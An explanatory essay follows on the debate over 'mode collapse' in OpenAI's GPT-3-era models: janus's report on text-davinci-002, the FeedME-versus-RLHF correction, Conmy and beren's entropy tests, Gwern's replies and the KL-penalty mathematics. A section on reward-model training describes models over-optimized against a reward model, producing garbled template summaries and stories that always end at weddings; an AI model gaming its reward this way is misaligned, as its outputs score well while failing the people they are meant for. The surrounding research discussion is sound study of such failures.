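# "RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse" and the debate over janus's report

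## Janus's report of repetitive answers, and the mistake about how the model was trained

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, described an OpenAI language model, text-davinci-002, that gave nearly the same answer each time it received the same question. Janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that turns people's judgments of a model's answers into a score for the model to maximize. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and janus published a correction eleven days later. In March 2023 Arthur Conmy and beren (the researcher Beren Millidge) reported, in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, that a related model trained with RLHF did not show the same repetitiveness.

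### The training methods and the four models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-3) comes next. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs on the same prompt diverge as soon as they draw different tokens. If one token has a 99% probability at every step, a fifty-token answer comes out word for word the same about 60% of the time.

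Users can adjust the model's token probabilities with a setting called temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

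A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. It scores best when its probabilities match real frequencies, so if writers continue a sentence in ten equally common ways, an ideal base model gives each a 10% probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller, fixed set of example answers. It teaches the model to respond in a question-and-answer format, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* explains.

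OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the further steps that RLHF adds. Labelers first write demonstrations, and the company fine-tunes a model on them. Labelers then compare pairs of model outputs, and the company trains a reward model to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes this sequence as the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023, before developers moved on to more varied ones.

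OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a procedure it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It uses human feedback only to select which samples the model imitates. Some LessWrong commenters counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning because it pushes a model towards highly rated outputs. In the narrower usage, RLHF means optimization against a reward model, which FeedME doesn't have.

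Four OpenAI models figure in the dispute:

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | the original GPT-3 base model | none |
| code-davinci-002 | a later base model, of the GPT-3.5 generation | none |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | RLHF, with PPO |

### What janus observed

Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) appeared on 8 November on LessWrong and at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the work. Janus called it an "infodump" and held back a section of hypotheses. The term "mode collapse" came from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that tends to produce only a few kinds of picture. Janus used the term for a language model's drastic biases towards particular completions and patterns.

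The opening example was the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer to this question and individuals must decide for themselves. It often assigned the chosen token a probability above 99%. Davinci's completions of the same prompt varied widely. Text-davinci-002 answered "Are AIs real?" with almost the same template. Janus first guessed at a mundane explanation, that OpenAI's training examples probably included tactful answers to controversial questions and the model had overfitted to them, so anything resembling a controversial question triggered the stock reply.

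That guess looked insufficient after janus had the model write greentexts, which are clipped first-person anecdotes from the message board 4chan with a narrator called "anon". In these, anon was an attorney whom the Google chatbot LaMDA had hired through Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had publicly argued that LaMDA was sentient. Anon kept leaving just as the story got going. When janus restarted the text from a slightly later point, anon left again, and almost nothing varied except whether the Google employee felt "disappointed", "relieved" or, once, "crestfallen". OpenAI's labelers had probably rated few texts like these. Janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text far from anything in the fine-tuning data.

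The random-number tests are the closest thing in the post to a measurement. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly favored one number, usually 97, 33 or 42, giving it a probability of roughly 10% to 70% depending on the prompt. Janus noted that people are bad at picking numbers at random, so a model that imitates a person naming a number should be biased too. To avoid this possible confounder, Janus tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still favored one outcome, this time the highest number on the die.

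Text-davinci-002 was not fine-tuned from davinci, so comparing the two could have been misleading. But janus noted that code-davinci-002, the more likely starting point, gave number predictions much like davinci's and apparently unrelated to text-davinci-002's. This indicates that the change happened during fine-tuning.

Text-davinci-002's answers became more varied when the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter. Its distribution was then flatter than davinci's, though still less even than code-davinci-002's. Putting the same code inside a chat worked much less well. So the model could still spread its probabilities, but whether it did depended on the format. Questions and instructions, the formats closest to the fine-tuning data, were the most likely to cause collapse. A prompt with varied worked examples could sometimes prevent it. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside had posted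 GPT-3's hopeless descriptions of the shapes of letters, all built from the same few rectangles and lines. Janus got fairly accurate descriptions from text-davinci-002 by first showing it several letters, each described in a different way.

Some people told janus that the repetitive answers simply came from a lower effective temperature. If so, raising the temperature should make the answers varied again. At 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the samples soon turned into nonsense, but until then they still followed the "no one answer" template.

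Invented figures show how both can happen. Suppose the template's next token has 99% of the probability, a sensible alternative has 1%, and 50,000 nonsense tokens have a billionth each. At temperature 1.4, the template token still gets about 95%. At 1.9 it gets 50%, the nonsense tokens together get 46%, and the sensible alternative gets only 4%, so raising the temperature adds much more nonsense than sensible variety. Janus inferred that fine-tuning had destroyed some of the information in the probabilities' relative sizes, and that no uniform adjustment could restore it. Text-davinci-002's sensible alternatives still mostly ranked near the top, though their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero.

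Janus's other argument against the temperature explanation was that the model returned to the same endings after its text was edited. At temperature 0, janus changed a word in the middle of a finished answer about bugs and had the model write the rest again. The new text fitted the change but reached almost the same ending. When janus then inserted a sentence in which people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, the final sentence returned word for word. Janus called such endings attractors, after the states to which a dynamical system returns when disturbed, and reported finding nothing comparable in the base model, even at low temperature. Janus needed several more edits to get an answer in which bugs were probably real, and the model's token probabilities stayed very high in that answer too.

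To janus, this looked more like the behavior of a goal-directed agent than of a simulator of possible texts, though janus said they didn't know what the resemblance meant. A commenter thought this was a stretch, because in the bugs example the middle of the answer never had any bearing on its last sentence. The commenter said the case would have been much stronger if the model had produced intermediate steps that led logically to the fixed conclusion. That seems right, since a model that had only memorized a closing line would return to it after janus's edits just as reliably as a model pursuing a goal.

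### Two examples from real reward-model training

Janus also collected cases from other people, and two of them did involve a reward model. One came from OpenAI's earlier research on summarization. A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model trained against it for too long can produce outputs that score well but that no person would want. OpenAI had deliberately trained one summarizer past that point and published samples. Its summaries of post after post from an advice forum followed a single template that included "postponees", "negatively effecting" and "thoghtwise", and at least one ended with "pls halp".

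Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, told janus that his team had accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. For every fiction prompt the team tried, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the story got there by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Text-davinci-002, by contrast, had different attractors for different sorts of prompt. Janus speculated that separate attractors might merge into one as optimization continues.

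Janus's claim about RLHF later had to depend entirely on these two cases, which are weak support for it. Both models were optimized far more than a developer would choose for a product. The wedding story is also an anecdote, which janus retold from memory as "something like this".

### How often the evasive answer came up

A commenter asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" and tabulated how the replies began. "Yes" had a probability of 38.46% and usually led to "Yes, bugs are real". "There", the start of the evasive answer, had a probability of 35.53%. "B" had 12% and always led to "Bugs are real." At temperature 0, the reply was always a plain statement that bugs are real. When a request to answer clearly and concisely preceded the question, over 95% of replies were straightforward.

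The commenter said it was misleading to present the model as always denying that there was a definite answer, but that this wasn't critical to the post. A second commenter got the same figures and wanted the 36% added to the post, which had left them with an estimate nearer 90%. A third objected that the point mattered more than the first commenter had allowed, having originally called it "inconsequential". The first commenter partly agreed, saying that the explicit arguments still held because the model's entropy (the evenness of its probabilities) really was extremely low, but that the example added to a general hostility to text-davinci-002 and RLHF, which might be much of what readers took away.

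The replication supports this. Three stock openings account for 86% of the replies, a very narrow range for a model sampled at temperature 1. But the replication weakens the impression that the model nearly always gave an absurd answer. Another commenter got decent greentexts at temperature 1 just by asking for a long one.

### The correction

On 19 November janus posted *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources had told janus that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. Janus cut "due to RLHF" from the end of the original post's title and left the body unchanged, but added a note at the top asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post named RLHF as the model's training method. The observations did not depend on whether the model was trained with RLHF. Janus also maintained that RLHF did produce mode collapse and attractors, citing the summarizer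 and the wedding parties, so the only news was that another method produced them as well.

Janus could not yet say what the other method was. In late November, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. A commenter reported under the update that the index listed FeedME as the training method for text-davinci-002 and RLHF with PPO for text-davinci-003. Somebody then asked Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, which models had written the samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7. According to the questioner, Leike answered "A mix of previously trained models", with very few samples, if any, from base models. This left open whether text-davinci-002's repetitive answers came from training on samples written by models that had gone through RLHF.

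LessWrong had already curated the post, which is how the site recommends its best work. In the curation notice, the curator had praised the examples for showing how RLHF changes a language model. The notice was later edited to acknowledge that this was wrong and that the post would probably not have been curated if the facts had been known.

### How the error spread

The confusion began with the name InstructGPT. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's announcement described RLHF as the "core technique" behind its InstructGPT models and said that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API, the paid service through which outside programmers use its models. Readers would naturally take these to be the same models. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) treats them as the same, reporting that researchers trained InstructGPT on people's ratings and that it "is now the default one for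 OpenAI's API". OpenAI's documentation later listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model.

OpenAI had disclosed the difference in a footnote. It wrote that the API versions were updated models that used the same human feedback data and "a similar but slightly different training method", which a forthcoming publication would describe. Janus found the footnote only on the day of the update.

Janus also believed the model had been trained with RLHF because that seemed to explain so much of its behavior. Pretraining rewards a model for being no more confident than the data justify, and text-davinci-002 was far too confident about exact wordings. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores best and does not reward variety. Janus had also talked for months with dozens of people about odd behavior "due to RLHF" in a well-known model, and nobody objected. The post's acknowledgments thank people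 at Anthropic and OpenAI for discussions, and also name Beren Millidge, who later co-wrote the March 2023 reply. Janus wrote of having perhaps mistaken the absence of contradiction for confirmation, and apologized for helping to spread the error.

In February 2025, a LessWrong post titled "OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF" revived the question of blame. Its writer had thought OpenAI deceitful in business but honest about research, and now called this "a pretty definitive case of lying". A commenter disagreed, saying that OpenAI had never explicitly stated that text-davinci-002 was the model from the InstructGPT paper. The commenter granted that anyone who read the documentation less than very carefully could easily believe it, and that OpenAI had done little to clear things up, although individual researchers had. The writer challenged the commenter to name one person who had avoided the mistake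 between the January announcement and the model index, and said Leike's public remarks didn't count because they came after the index. The writer accused OpenAI of having lied, or at the very least having been extremely misleading, for ten months.

"Lied" is hard to defend because OpenAI stated in the footnote in January 2022 that the methods differed. "Extremely misleading" is easier to defend, because the main text pointed readers to the wrong conclusion and "slightly different" is an odd way to describe leaving out the reinforcement learning.

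The claim spread further than the correction. On 8 February 2023, eleven weeks after the update, one part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a series of posts on the safe use of models that predict text, still cited janus's post as evidence about RLHF. In another LessWrong discussion, a writer cited "Janus' work on mode collapse" for the claim that RLHF alters a model's expectations about the world in unintuitive ways. A commenter replied that the work concerned a FeedME model, so it was evidence that supervised fine-tuning can lead to strange output and no evidence at all about RLHF. The writer then pointed to the post's section on prior work, which described the summarizer and the wedding parties.

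## What Conmy and beren tested, and what the replies said about the measure

OpenAI released text-davinci-003, its RLHF model, in late November 2022, after janus's two posts. Anyone with API access could now check whether RLHF produced the behavior janus had described. Conmy and beren did so in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, published on 20 March 2023 as part of their work at Conjecture. They called themselves "confident but not certain". They mainly claimed that janus's results do not reproduce in text-davinci-003. They added that an RLHF model's output sometimes has higher entropy than a base model's, and that OpenAI's supervised fine-tuned model collapses more than its RLHF model.

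"Differentially" in the title refers to a comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Conmy and beren said they had not seen good evidence, or a strong argument, that RLHF narrows a model's output more than supervised fine-tuning does, but they did not deny that RLHF can narrow it.

### Entropy as a definition of mode collapse

For their test, Conmy and beren defined mode collapse as a large increase in the model's confidence in its output and a fall in the entropy of its output distribution. This is narrower than janus's usage, which also covered stock phrases and recurring plots.

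Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If option i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The surprise of drawing option i is −ln pᵢ, which is zero if the option is certain and large if it is unlikely. The entropy H is the average surprise of a draw, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The value e^H is easier to picture than H because it is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy.

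Take a model that names an integer from 0 to 100, so that there are 101 options:

| Distribution | Entropy in nats | Equivalent number of equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 integers equally likely | 4.62 | 101 |
| 97 at 10%, the rest even | 4.47 | 87 |
| 97 at 50%, the rest even | 3.00 | 20 |
| 97 at 70%, the rest even | 1.99 | 7 |
| 97 at 100% | 0 | 1 |

In the 50% case, 97 contributes 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35 nats. The other hundred integers have a probability of 0.5% each and together contribute 0.5 × ln 200, or 2.65 nats.

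Entropy is good at detecting a strong preference for one number but bad at detecting a mild one. Janus had reported favorite numbers with probabilities of roughly 10% to 70%. A 70% favorite cuts entropy by more than half, but a 10% favorite barely changes it, even though a favorite such as 97 is then about ten times as likely as it would be if every number were equally likely.

### The random-number prompts

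Conmy and beren took two prompts from janus. One is a bare question asking for a random integer between 0 and 100, followed by the start of an answer. The other puts the same request inside a conversation with a friendly AI assistant. They added a third question that asks for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100. Their last two prompts imitate a Python session and a command line, each calling a random-number function, rather than a question to an assistant. Each prompt stops just before the number, so the model's next-token probabilities are its distribution over answers.

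OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only some of the tokens, so Conmy and beren could not calculate the entropy exactly. They drew uncertainty bars to show how high it could be if the model spread its remaining probability evenly over every token other than the numbers 0 to 100, since an even spread has the highest entropy. If 5% of the probability is missing, for example, it adds 0.15 nats if it all sits on one token, but 0.69 nats if it is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens.

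Conmy and beren accepted that text-davinci-002 collapsed on both of janus's prompts, but text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97 on the first. When they compared the models on four prompts (janus's two, the Python session and the command line), they saw no noticeable tendency for the base model to have higher entropy than the others.

The first result is the stronger one. If RLHF generally made a model fixate on one number, text-davinci-003 should have done so here, and it didn't. The comparison across four prompts is weaker evidence, because two of them imitated a computer session, the kind of format in which janus had already found text-davinci-002's numbers fairly varied. Conmy and beren acknowledged that these two prompts were formatted unlike fine-tuning data. They invited readers to find a version of the prompts that led to collapse, and reported that their own early attempts to rewrite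 them as questions had not.

A commenter under janus's post had noticed earlier that text-davinci-003's probabilities were flatter and looked much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. But the commenter had trouble comparing the models on a prompt about rolling a six-sided die. Text-davinci-002 gave the number 6 a probability above 73%. Text-davinci-003 gave the digits 1 to 6 almost no probability, and was more likely to write an "X" or a blank line to fill in. The commenter could have made it output a digit by adjusting the token scores through the API, but doubted that the ratios between such unlikely tokens meant anything.

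Conmy and beren ran into a similar problem on their third prompt, where text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer with a number from 0 to 100. Next-token entropy measures variety in the answers only if the next token is the answer. If one model is about to name a number and another is about to write something else, their entropies measure variety in different choices.

Janus had speculated that text-davinci-002 became repetitive because OpenAI had trained it on samples from RLHF models. Conmy and beren replied that text-davinci-003's lack of collapse suggests that RLHF samples are not generally collapsed, so some other part of the training probably caused the repetition. This inference is weak because text-davinci-003 appeared months after text-davinci-002 and can't have produced the earlier model's training samples, and nobody outside OpenAI had examined the models that did.

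### The greentext check

Janus had found it strange that text-davinci-002's greentexts kept ending with the narrator leaving. Conmy and beren gave davinci the opening of one such story, up to a line where the narrator says machines are not people and have no rights. They believed nothing up to that point mentioned leaving. At temperature 0.3, the narrator left in six of the first ten completions. Three others got stuck repeating a few sentences, and one did neither.

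Conmy and beren concluded that janus, who had looked at only one model's responses, had overstated how unlikely the departure was. They are right on this point, since a base model produces it without any fine-tuning, and leaving is evidently an ordinary way for this story to continue.

The check can't show much more than that. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. The low temperature is an even bigger limitation. A token that is twice as likely as its rival at temperature 1 becomes ten times as likely at 0.3, so davinci's preference for leaving could be slight and still dominate these ten samples. The endless loops are also a known problem with base models at low temperature.

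The low-temperature test is still relevant to one of janus's claims. Janus had reported finding no attractors in the base model, davinci, comparable to text-davinci-002's, even at low temperature, but in this test davinci kept returning to one event. This is only a partial counterexample because Conmy and beren, unlike janus, did not edit the text midway.

### The wrong base model

The first version of the post used davinci as the base model throughout. A commenter, apparently named Jenner, pointed out that the correct base model was code-davinci-002. Conmy and beren reran the number prompts with that model and made it the main comparison.

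Conmy and beren said that switching from davinci to code-davinci-002 made little difference to their observations, with one exception. In the original version, davinci had by far the lowest entropy on the third prompt, the opposite of what janus's readers expected. No case was as stark with code-davinci-002. Conmy and beren left the result in place and added a note calling it "somewhat weaker than hoped". The greentext check still uses davinci, the older model.

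This correction removes the best support for the claim that an RLHF model can have higher entropy than its base model. It doesn't affect the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which doesn't involve davinci. Another commenter noted that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 from its API and apparently would not offer the GPT-4 base model there either, which made it harder for outsiders to repeat the test against the right baseline.

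### What token entropy misses

The main objection came from a commenter who was apparently Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had long used GPT-3 to write poetry and fiction. The commenter described spending an evening on Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Gwern's newsletter for that month, *March 2023 News* (2023), lists a trial of tanka, the best-known form of waka, with a similar verdict on text-davinci-002.

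Gwern got no usable poem from text-davinci-003. Its verses were all sentimental, like greeting cards, while text-davinci-002 readily varied its topics and even switched to other forms. Gwern thought the narrowing was obvious to anyone who used the models, so janus might be "right for the wrong reasons" even if janus's particular examples were coincidences or did not replicate.

Gwern suggested that Conmy and beren had not found mode collapse because they had measured the wrong thing. A chess grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent may have several equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to victory. Similarly, a model may have many ways to word each sentence of a story that always ends in the same place. Gwern thought the model whose stories ended in wedding parties might well have had as much entropy at each token as other models, or more, with all sorts of odd events before the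 wedding.

Such a collapse can have little effect on a text's total entropy, as a calculation with invented figures shows. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the average entropy of each token given the tokens before it. Suppose a story has 200 tokens at 1 nat each, for a total of 200 nats, and the base model has ten equally likely kinds of ending. The choice of ending accounts for ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of that total. If training makes every story end at a wedding but leaves the wording as varied as before, the total entropy falls by about 1%.

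As a remedy, Gwern proposed either measuring entropy over longer sequences or comparing the meanings of whole samples. Judging by the figures above, the first would not help much by itself, because differences in wording would still outweigh differences in endings in a long text. The second looks more promising. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If a model's stories all mean much the same thing, their embeddings will be similar however much the wording differs.

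The objection does not undermine the random-number result, where a single token determines the answer. But it makes a result about numbers poor evidence about poems or stories, which many of the complaints were about.

Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied model, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003, but said this was an impression. The baseline was davinci because Gwern had not worked with code-davinci-002 enough to have an opinion on it.

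Some of the poems are in *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, a page where Gwern collected several models' attempts to complete William Empson's poem "This Last Pain". Gwern recalls on that page that he was delighted at first that text-davinci-003 could rhyme, then realized that it could do nothing else. Its completions are mostly neat rhymed stanzas, and many end in hope, love or heavenly light. An earlier model had produced free verse, bogus literary criticism and a made-up account of Empson burying a box in a school garden. Rhyme is a bad test of mode collapse here, because Empson's own stanzas rhyme and a good continuation should too. The consoling endings are better evidence, since Empson's opening offers little consolation. But Gwern chose which samples to keep, and the earlier model's output is more varied partly because that model was worse at following the task.

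### Conmy's reply and the GPT-4 result

Conmy replied that he had not meant to say janus's results were wrong. He had collected these numbers while looking for a clear example of mode collapse to study with interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. He agreed that mode collapse was hard to measure. He had already tried Gwern's second remedy, using OpenAI's embedding model and the straight-line distance between embeddings, but gave up because completions that looked similar came out far apart. He reported no figures, and a raw distance is hard to interpret without knowing the distances the same model gives for texts that plainly differ.

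*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) avoids embeddings by scoring a set of texts using only a base model's token probabilities. The score depends on how hard each text is for the model to predict given the earlier ones. A tenth wedding story should be easy to predict after nine others, even if its sentences are new. The method is close to Gwern's first remedy, except that it compares texts with one another.

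Conmy also asked whether Gwern believed that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both collapsed, but in different cases. Gwern replied that text-davinci-002 was collapsed too, only less stubbornly. It produced mediocre verse by default, but a better prompt or a few examples would get it to do something else, while text-davinci-003 resisted such steering. Gwern initially found GPT-4 about as easy to steer as text-davinci-002, then added a note that this optimism had been misplaced. This stubbornness is different from low entropy on a single prompt, and Conmy and beren's test did not measure it.

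Another commenter wondered whether ChatGPT's narrowness came from longer prompts or the hidden instructions OpenAI places before each conversation. That explanation would weaken the complaints about ChatGPT, but not Gwern's waka comparison, which used text-davinci-003 without the chat interface.

Conmy and beren also supplied some contrary evidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 came out after they had written their post, and they added a paragraph about it. The report tested whether the model was well calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI found that the model was poorly calibrated after RLHF, and Conmy and beren described this as an example of an RLHF model with lower entropy. They acknowledged that over-optimized models, such as janus's two examples, have lower entropy too. Their remaining claims were that the phenomenon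 was less clear-cut than LessWrong readers seemed to believe, and that they knew of no strong argument for RLHF being worse than fine-tuning.

The calibration result counts against the broad reading of their title, but it is only loosely related to repetitive stories. It concerns questions with a right answer, where a good model should concentrate its probability, and it shows that the model was more confident than its accuracy justified. The report compares only the base and finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from supervised fine-tuning and how much from RLHF.

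### Hamilton's 4,374 stories

Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that a loss of diversity becomes visible only across a whole body of output, and that casual users see just the improved quality. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), Sil Hamilton, then at McGill University, examined such a body of output to find out whether OpenAI's models could still write from the perspectives of many different people. Each prompt described an author by education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender. The prompts also varied in audience, type of story and wording of the request. Hamilton gave all 1,458 combinations to each of three models, sampling at temperature 1, which produced 4,374 stories.

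Conmy and beren tested davinci-instruct-beta, which had only supervised instruction tuning; text-davinci-003, which also had RLHF; and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, which had further training for conversation. They did not test text-davinci-002 or any base model.

Hamilton ran the stories through BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar content and lists the words typical of each group. Most stories from davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 did not fall into any coherent group. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo formed many more groups, some with typical words as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man". That model kept reusing the names Amara, Rachel and Mary, and the description of the author seemed to make little difference.

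Hamilton concluded that successive versions of GPT-3 suffer from increasing degrees of mode collapse, but the results fit a sudden change at gpt-3.5-turbo better than a steady increase. Text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF, yet its stories still looked much like those of the model that hadn't, which agrees with Conmy and beren's finding about numbers.

There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. The program counts incoherent stories as varied because they don't resemble other stories. When Hamilton asked for a folktale, davinci-instruct-beta wrote about a woman striding through downtown in jeans so new that they were tearing, with a concrete block tumbling behind her. The program also depends heavily on shared vocabulary, so it could miss the similar tone that Gwern disliked. Given a prompt that Hamilton prints, asking for a story by an American man, both text-davinci-003 and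 gpt-3.5-turbo wrote about a man called John at the end of his working day.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), which tries to trace a repetitive story back to the training data, lists Hamilton's study among the early observations of mode collapse after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Hamilton's design cannot separate those two causes, because the repetitive model and one of the varied models had both gone through RLHF. The difference between them might have come from the conversational training, new data or more RLHF.

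## Whether RLHF should narrow outputs more than supervised fine-tuning

Conmy and beren also had a theoretical reason to expect text-davinci-003 to keep more variety than text-davinci-002. The argument takes up one paragraph and a footnote of *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, and it has three premises:

- RLHF penalizes a model for diverging from a reference model.
- If two models diverge only a little, their entropies are close.
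- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty.

Conmy and beren tentatively concluded that RLHF should therefore preserve variety better than fine-tuning does, noting that OpenAI had published few details of its training. All three premises are partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because the reference model has usually already been fine-tuned.

### What the penalty allows

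The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model gives answer y the probability π(y) and the reference model gives it π_ref(y), then

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

This is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the trained model moves probability onto answers that are unlikely under the reference. RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the distribution that achieves the maximum:

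π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, each with a 25% probability under the reference model. One gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

| β | Favored answer | Each other answer | Equivalent number of equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 24% | 4.0 |
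| 1 | 48% | 17% | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.7% | 1.1 |

The same penalty can preserve nearly all the variety or almost none of it, depending on how large β is relative to the differences in reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes the optimum as avoiding mode collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. The 98% case meets this very weak standard, and so does text-davinci-002, since a language model of this kind never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

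The same work also splits the penalty into two parts, which helps to show what is right in Conmy and beren's premise:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The first term is a bonus for entropy. Conmy and beren point out in a footnote that a direct entropy bonus often reduces mode collapse in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the comparison is fair. But the second term is a bonus for answers that the reference model already makes likely. If the reference model makes one answer much more likely than the others, the second term pulls the trained model toward that answer.

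Conmy and beren described the penalty as one for moving away from the base model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the standard RLHF objective, in which the penalty is for moving away from the SFT model. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of 97 from about 1% to 50%, and the reward model scores all numbers equally. The optimum is then the SFT model's distribution, so 97 stays at 50%. The penalty can stop RLHF from narrowing a model further, but it can't restore variety that fine-tuning has removed. If text-davinci-003's own fine-tuning stage narrowed it less than FeedME narrowed text-davinci-002, that difference in fine-tuning could explain why text-davinci-003 was more varied.

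*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes the related point that the penalty carries the reference model's bias into the final model. Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. But if the reference model gives B 90% of the time, the trained model gives A only 14% of the time.

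### Whether RLHF needs safeguards at all

Gwern objected that reinforcement learning has a long history of mode collapse and of needing "hacks to stop it". Conmy replied that he didn't get that impression of RLHF. He said OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported that overfitting led to better human ratings, and that an Anthropic paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant mentioned in passing that the KL penalty might be wholly irrelevant.

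Gwern answered that, as far as he remembered, OpenAI had needed to keep training the model on its original raw text to get better results, which is "much like a KL penalty". Conmy agreed, and thought this continued training probably affected the finished model more than starting reinforcement learning from an overfitted SFT model did.

The exchange creates a problem for Conmy because, if the penalty is irrelevant, it can't be what kept text-davinci-003's numbers varied. Mixing in raw text might have helped, but through a different mechanism: it trains the model to keep predicting ordinary documents and doesn't directly control how varied the model's answers to users are.

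The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as the most popular way to control the optimization, still used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Its companion *Lecture 10* shows a run without the penalty (β = 0), in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned from automatically checked answers. The reward climbed while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture calls a healthy shape. Training without the penalty can therefore stay under control, but neither the reward nor the divergence measures the variety of outputs.

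### How far a small divergence limits entropy

In a footnote, Conmy and beren try to prove that a small KL divergence implies a small difference in entropy. One step assumes that a function's gradient is bounded for inputs between 0 and 1. But entropy is built from terms of the form x ln x, whose gradient, ln x + 1, goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero. The step therefore fails for probabilities near zero, which matter most for a language model because nearly all of the 50,000 or so tokens have such probabilities at any given point. Conmy and beren did warn that they had written the footnote quickly and that the constants might be too large for the result to matter in practice.

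The conclusion survives for a finite number of options, though with a weaker bound. It uses the total variation distance T, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, sets out the result for N options:

|H(p) − H(q)| ≤ T ln(N − 1) + h(T)

where h(T) = −T ln T − (1 − T) ln(1 − T). A standard result called Pinsker's inequality adds that T is at most √(KL/2). Provided that this value is no larger than 1 − 1/N, it can stand in for T in the bound.

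For the integers from 0 to 100, N is 101. A divergence of 0.1 nats limits T to 0.22, and the entropy can then differ by up to 1.56 nats. This is about a third of the maximum entropy, 4.62 nats, so even a small divergence allows a large change in entropy.

How much entropy a model can lose at a given KL divergence from the reference depends on the reference. If the reference gives every number the same probability, the fall in entropy equals the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.1 nats then removes only 0.1 nats of entropy, and complete collapse onto one number requires a divergence of 4.62 nats. With β at 0.2, the penalty for that collapse is 0.92, so always naming one number is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least that much.

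Now suppose fine-tuning has already brought 97 to 90.5%, with the rest spread evenly over the other hundred numbers. The remaining entropy is 0.75 nats. Removing all of it costs only 0.1 nats of divergence, or a penalty of 0.02. **The penalty is therefore weakest where fine-tuning has already narrowed the model most.**

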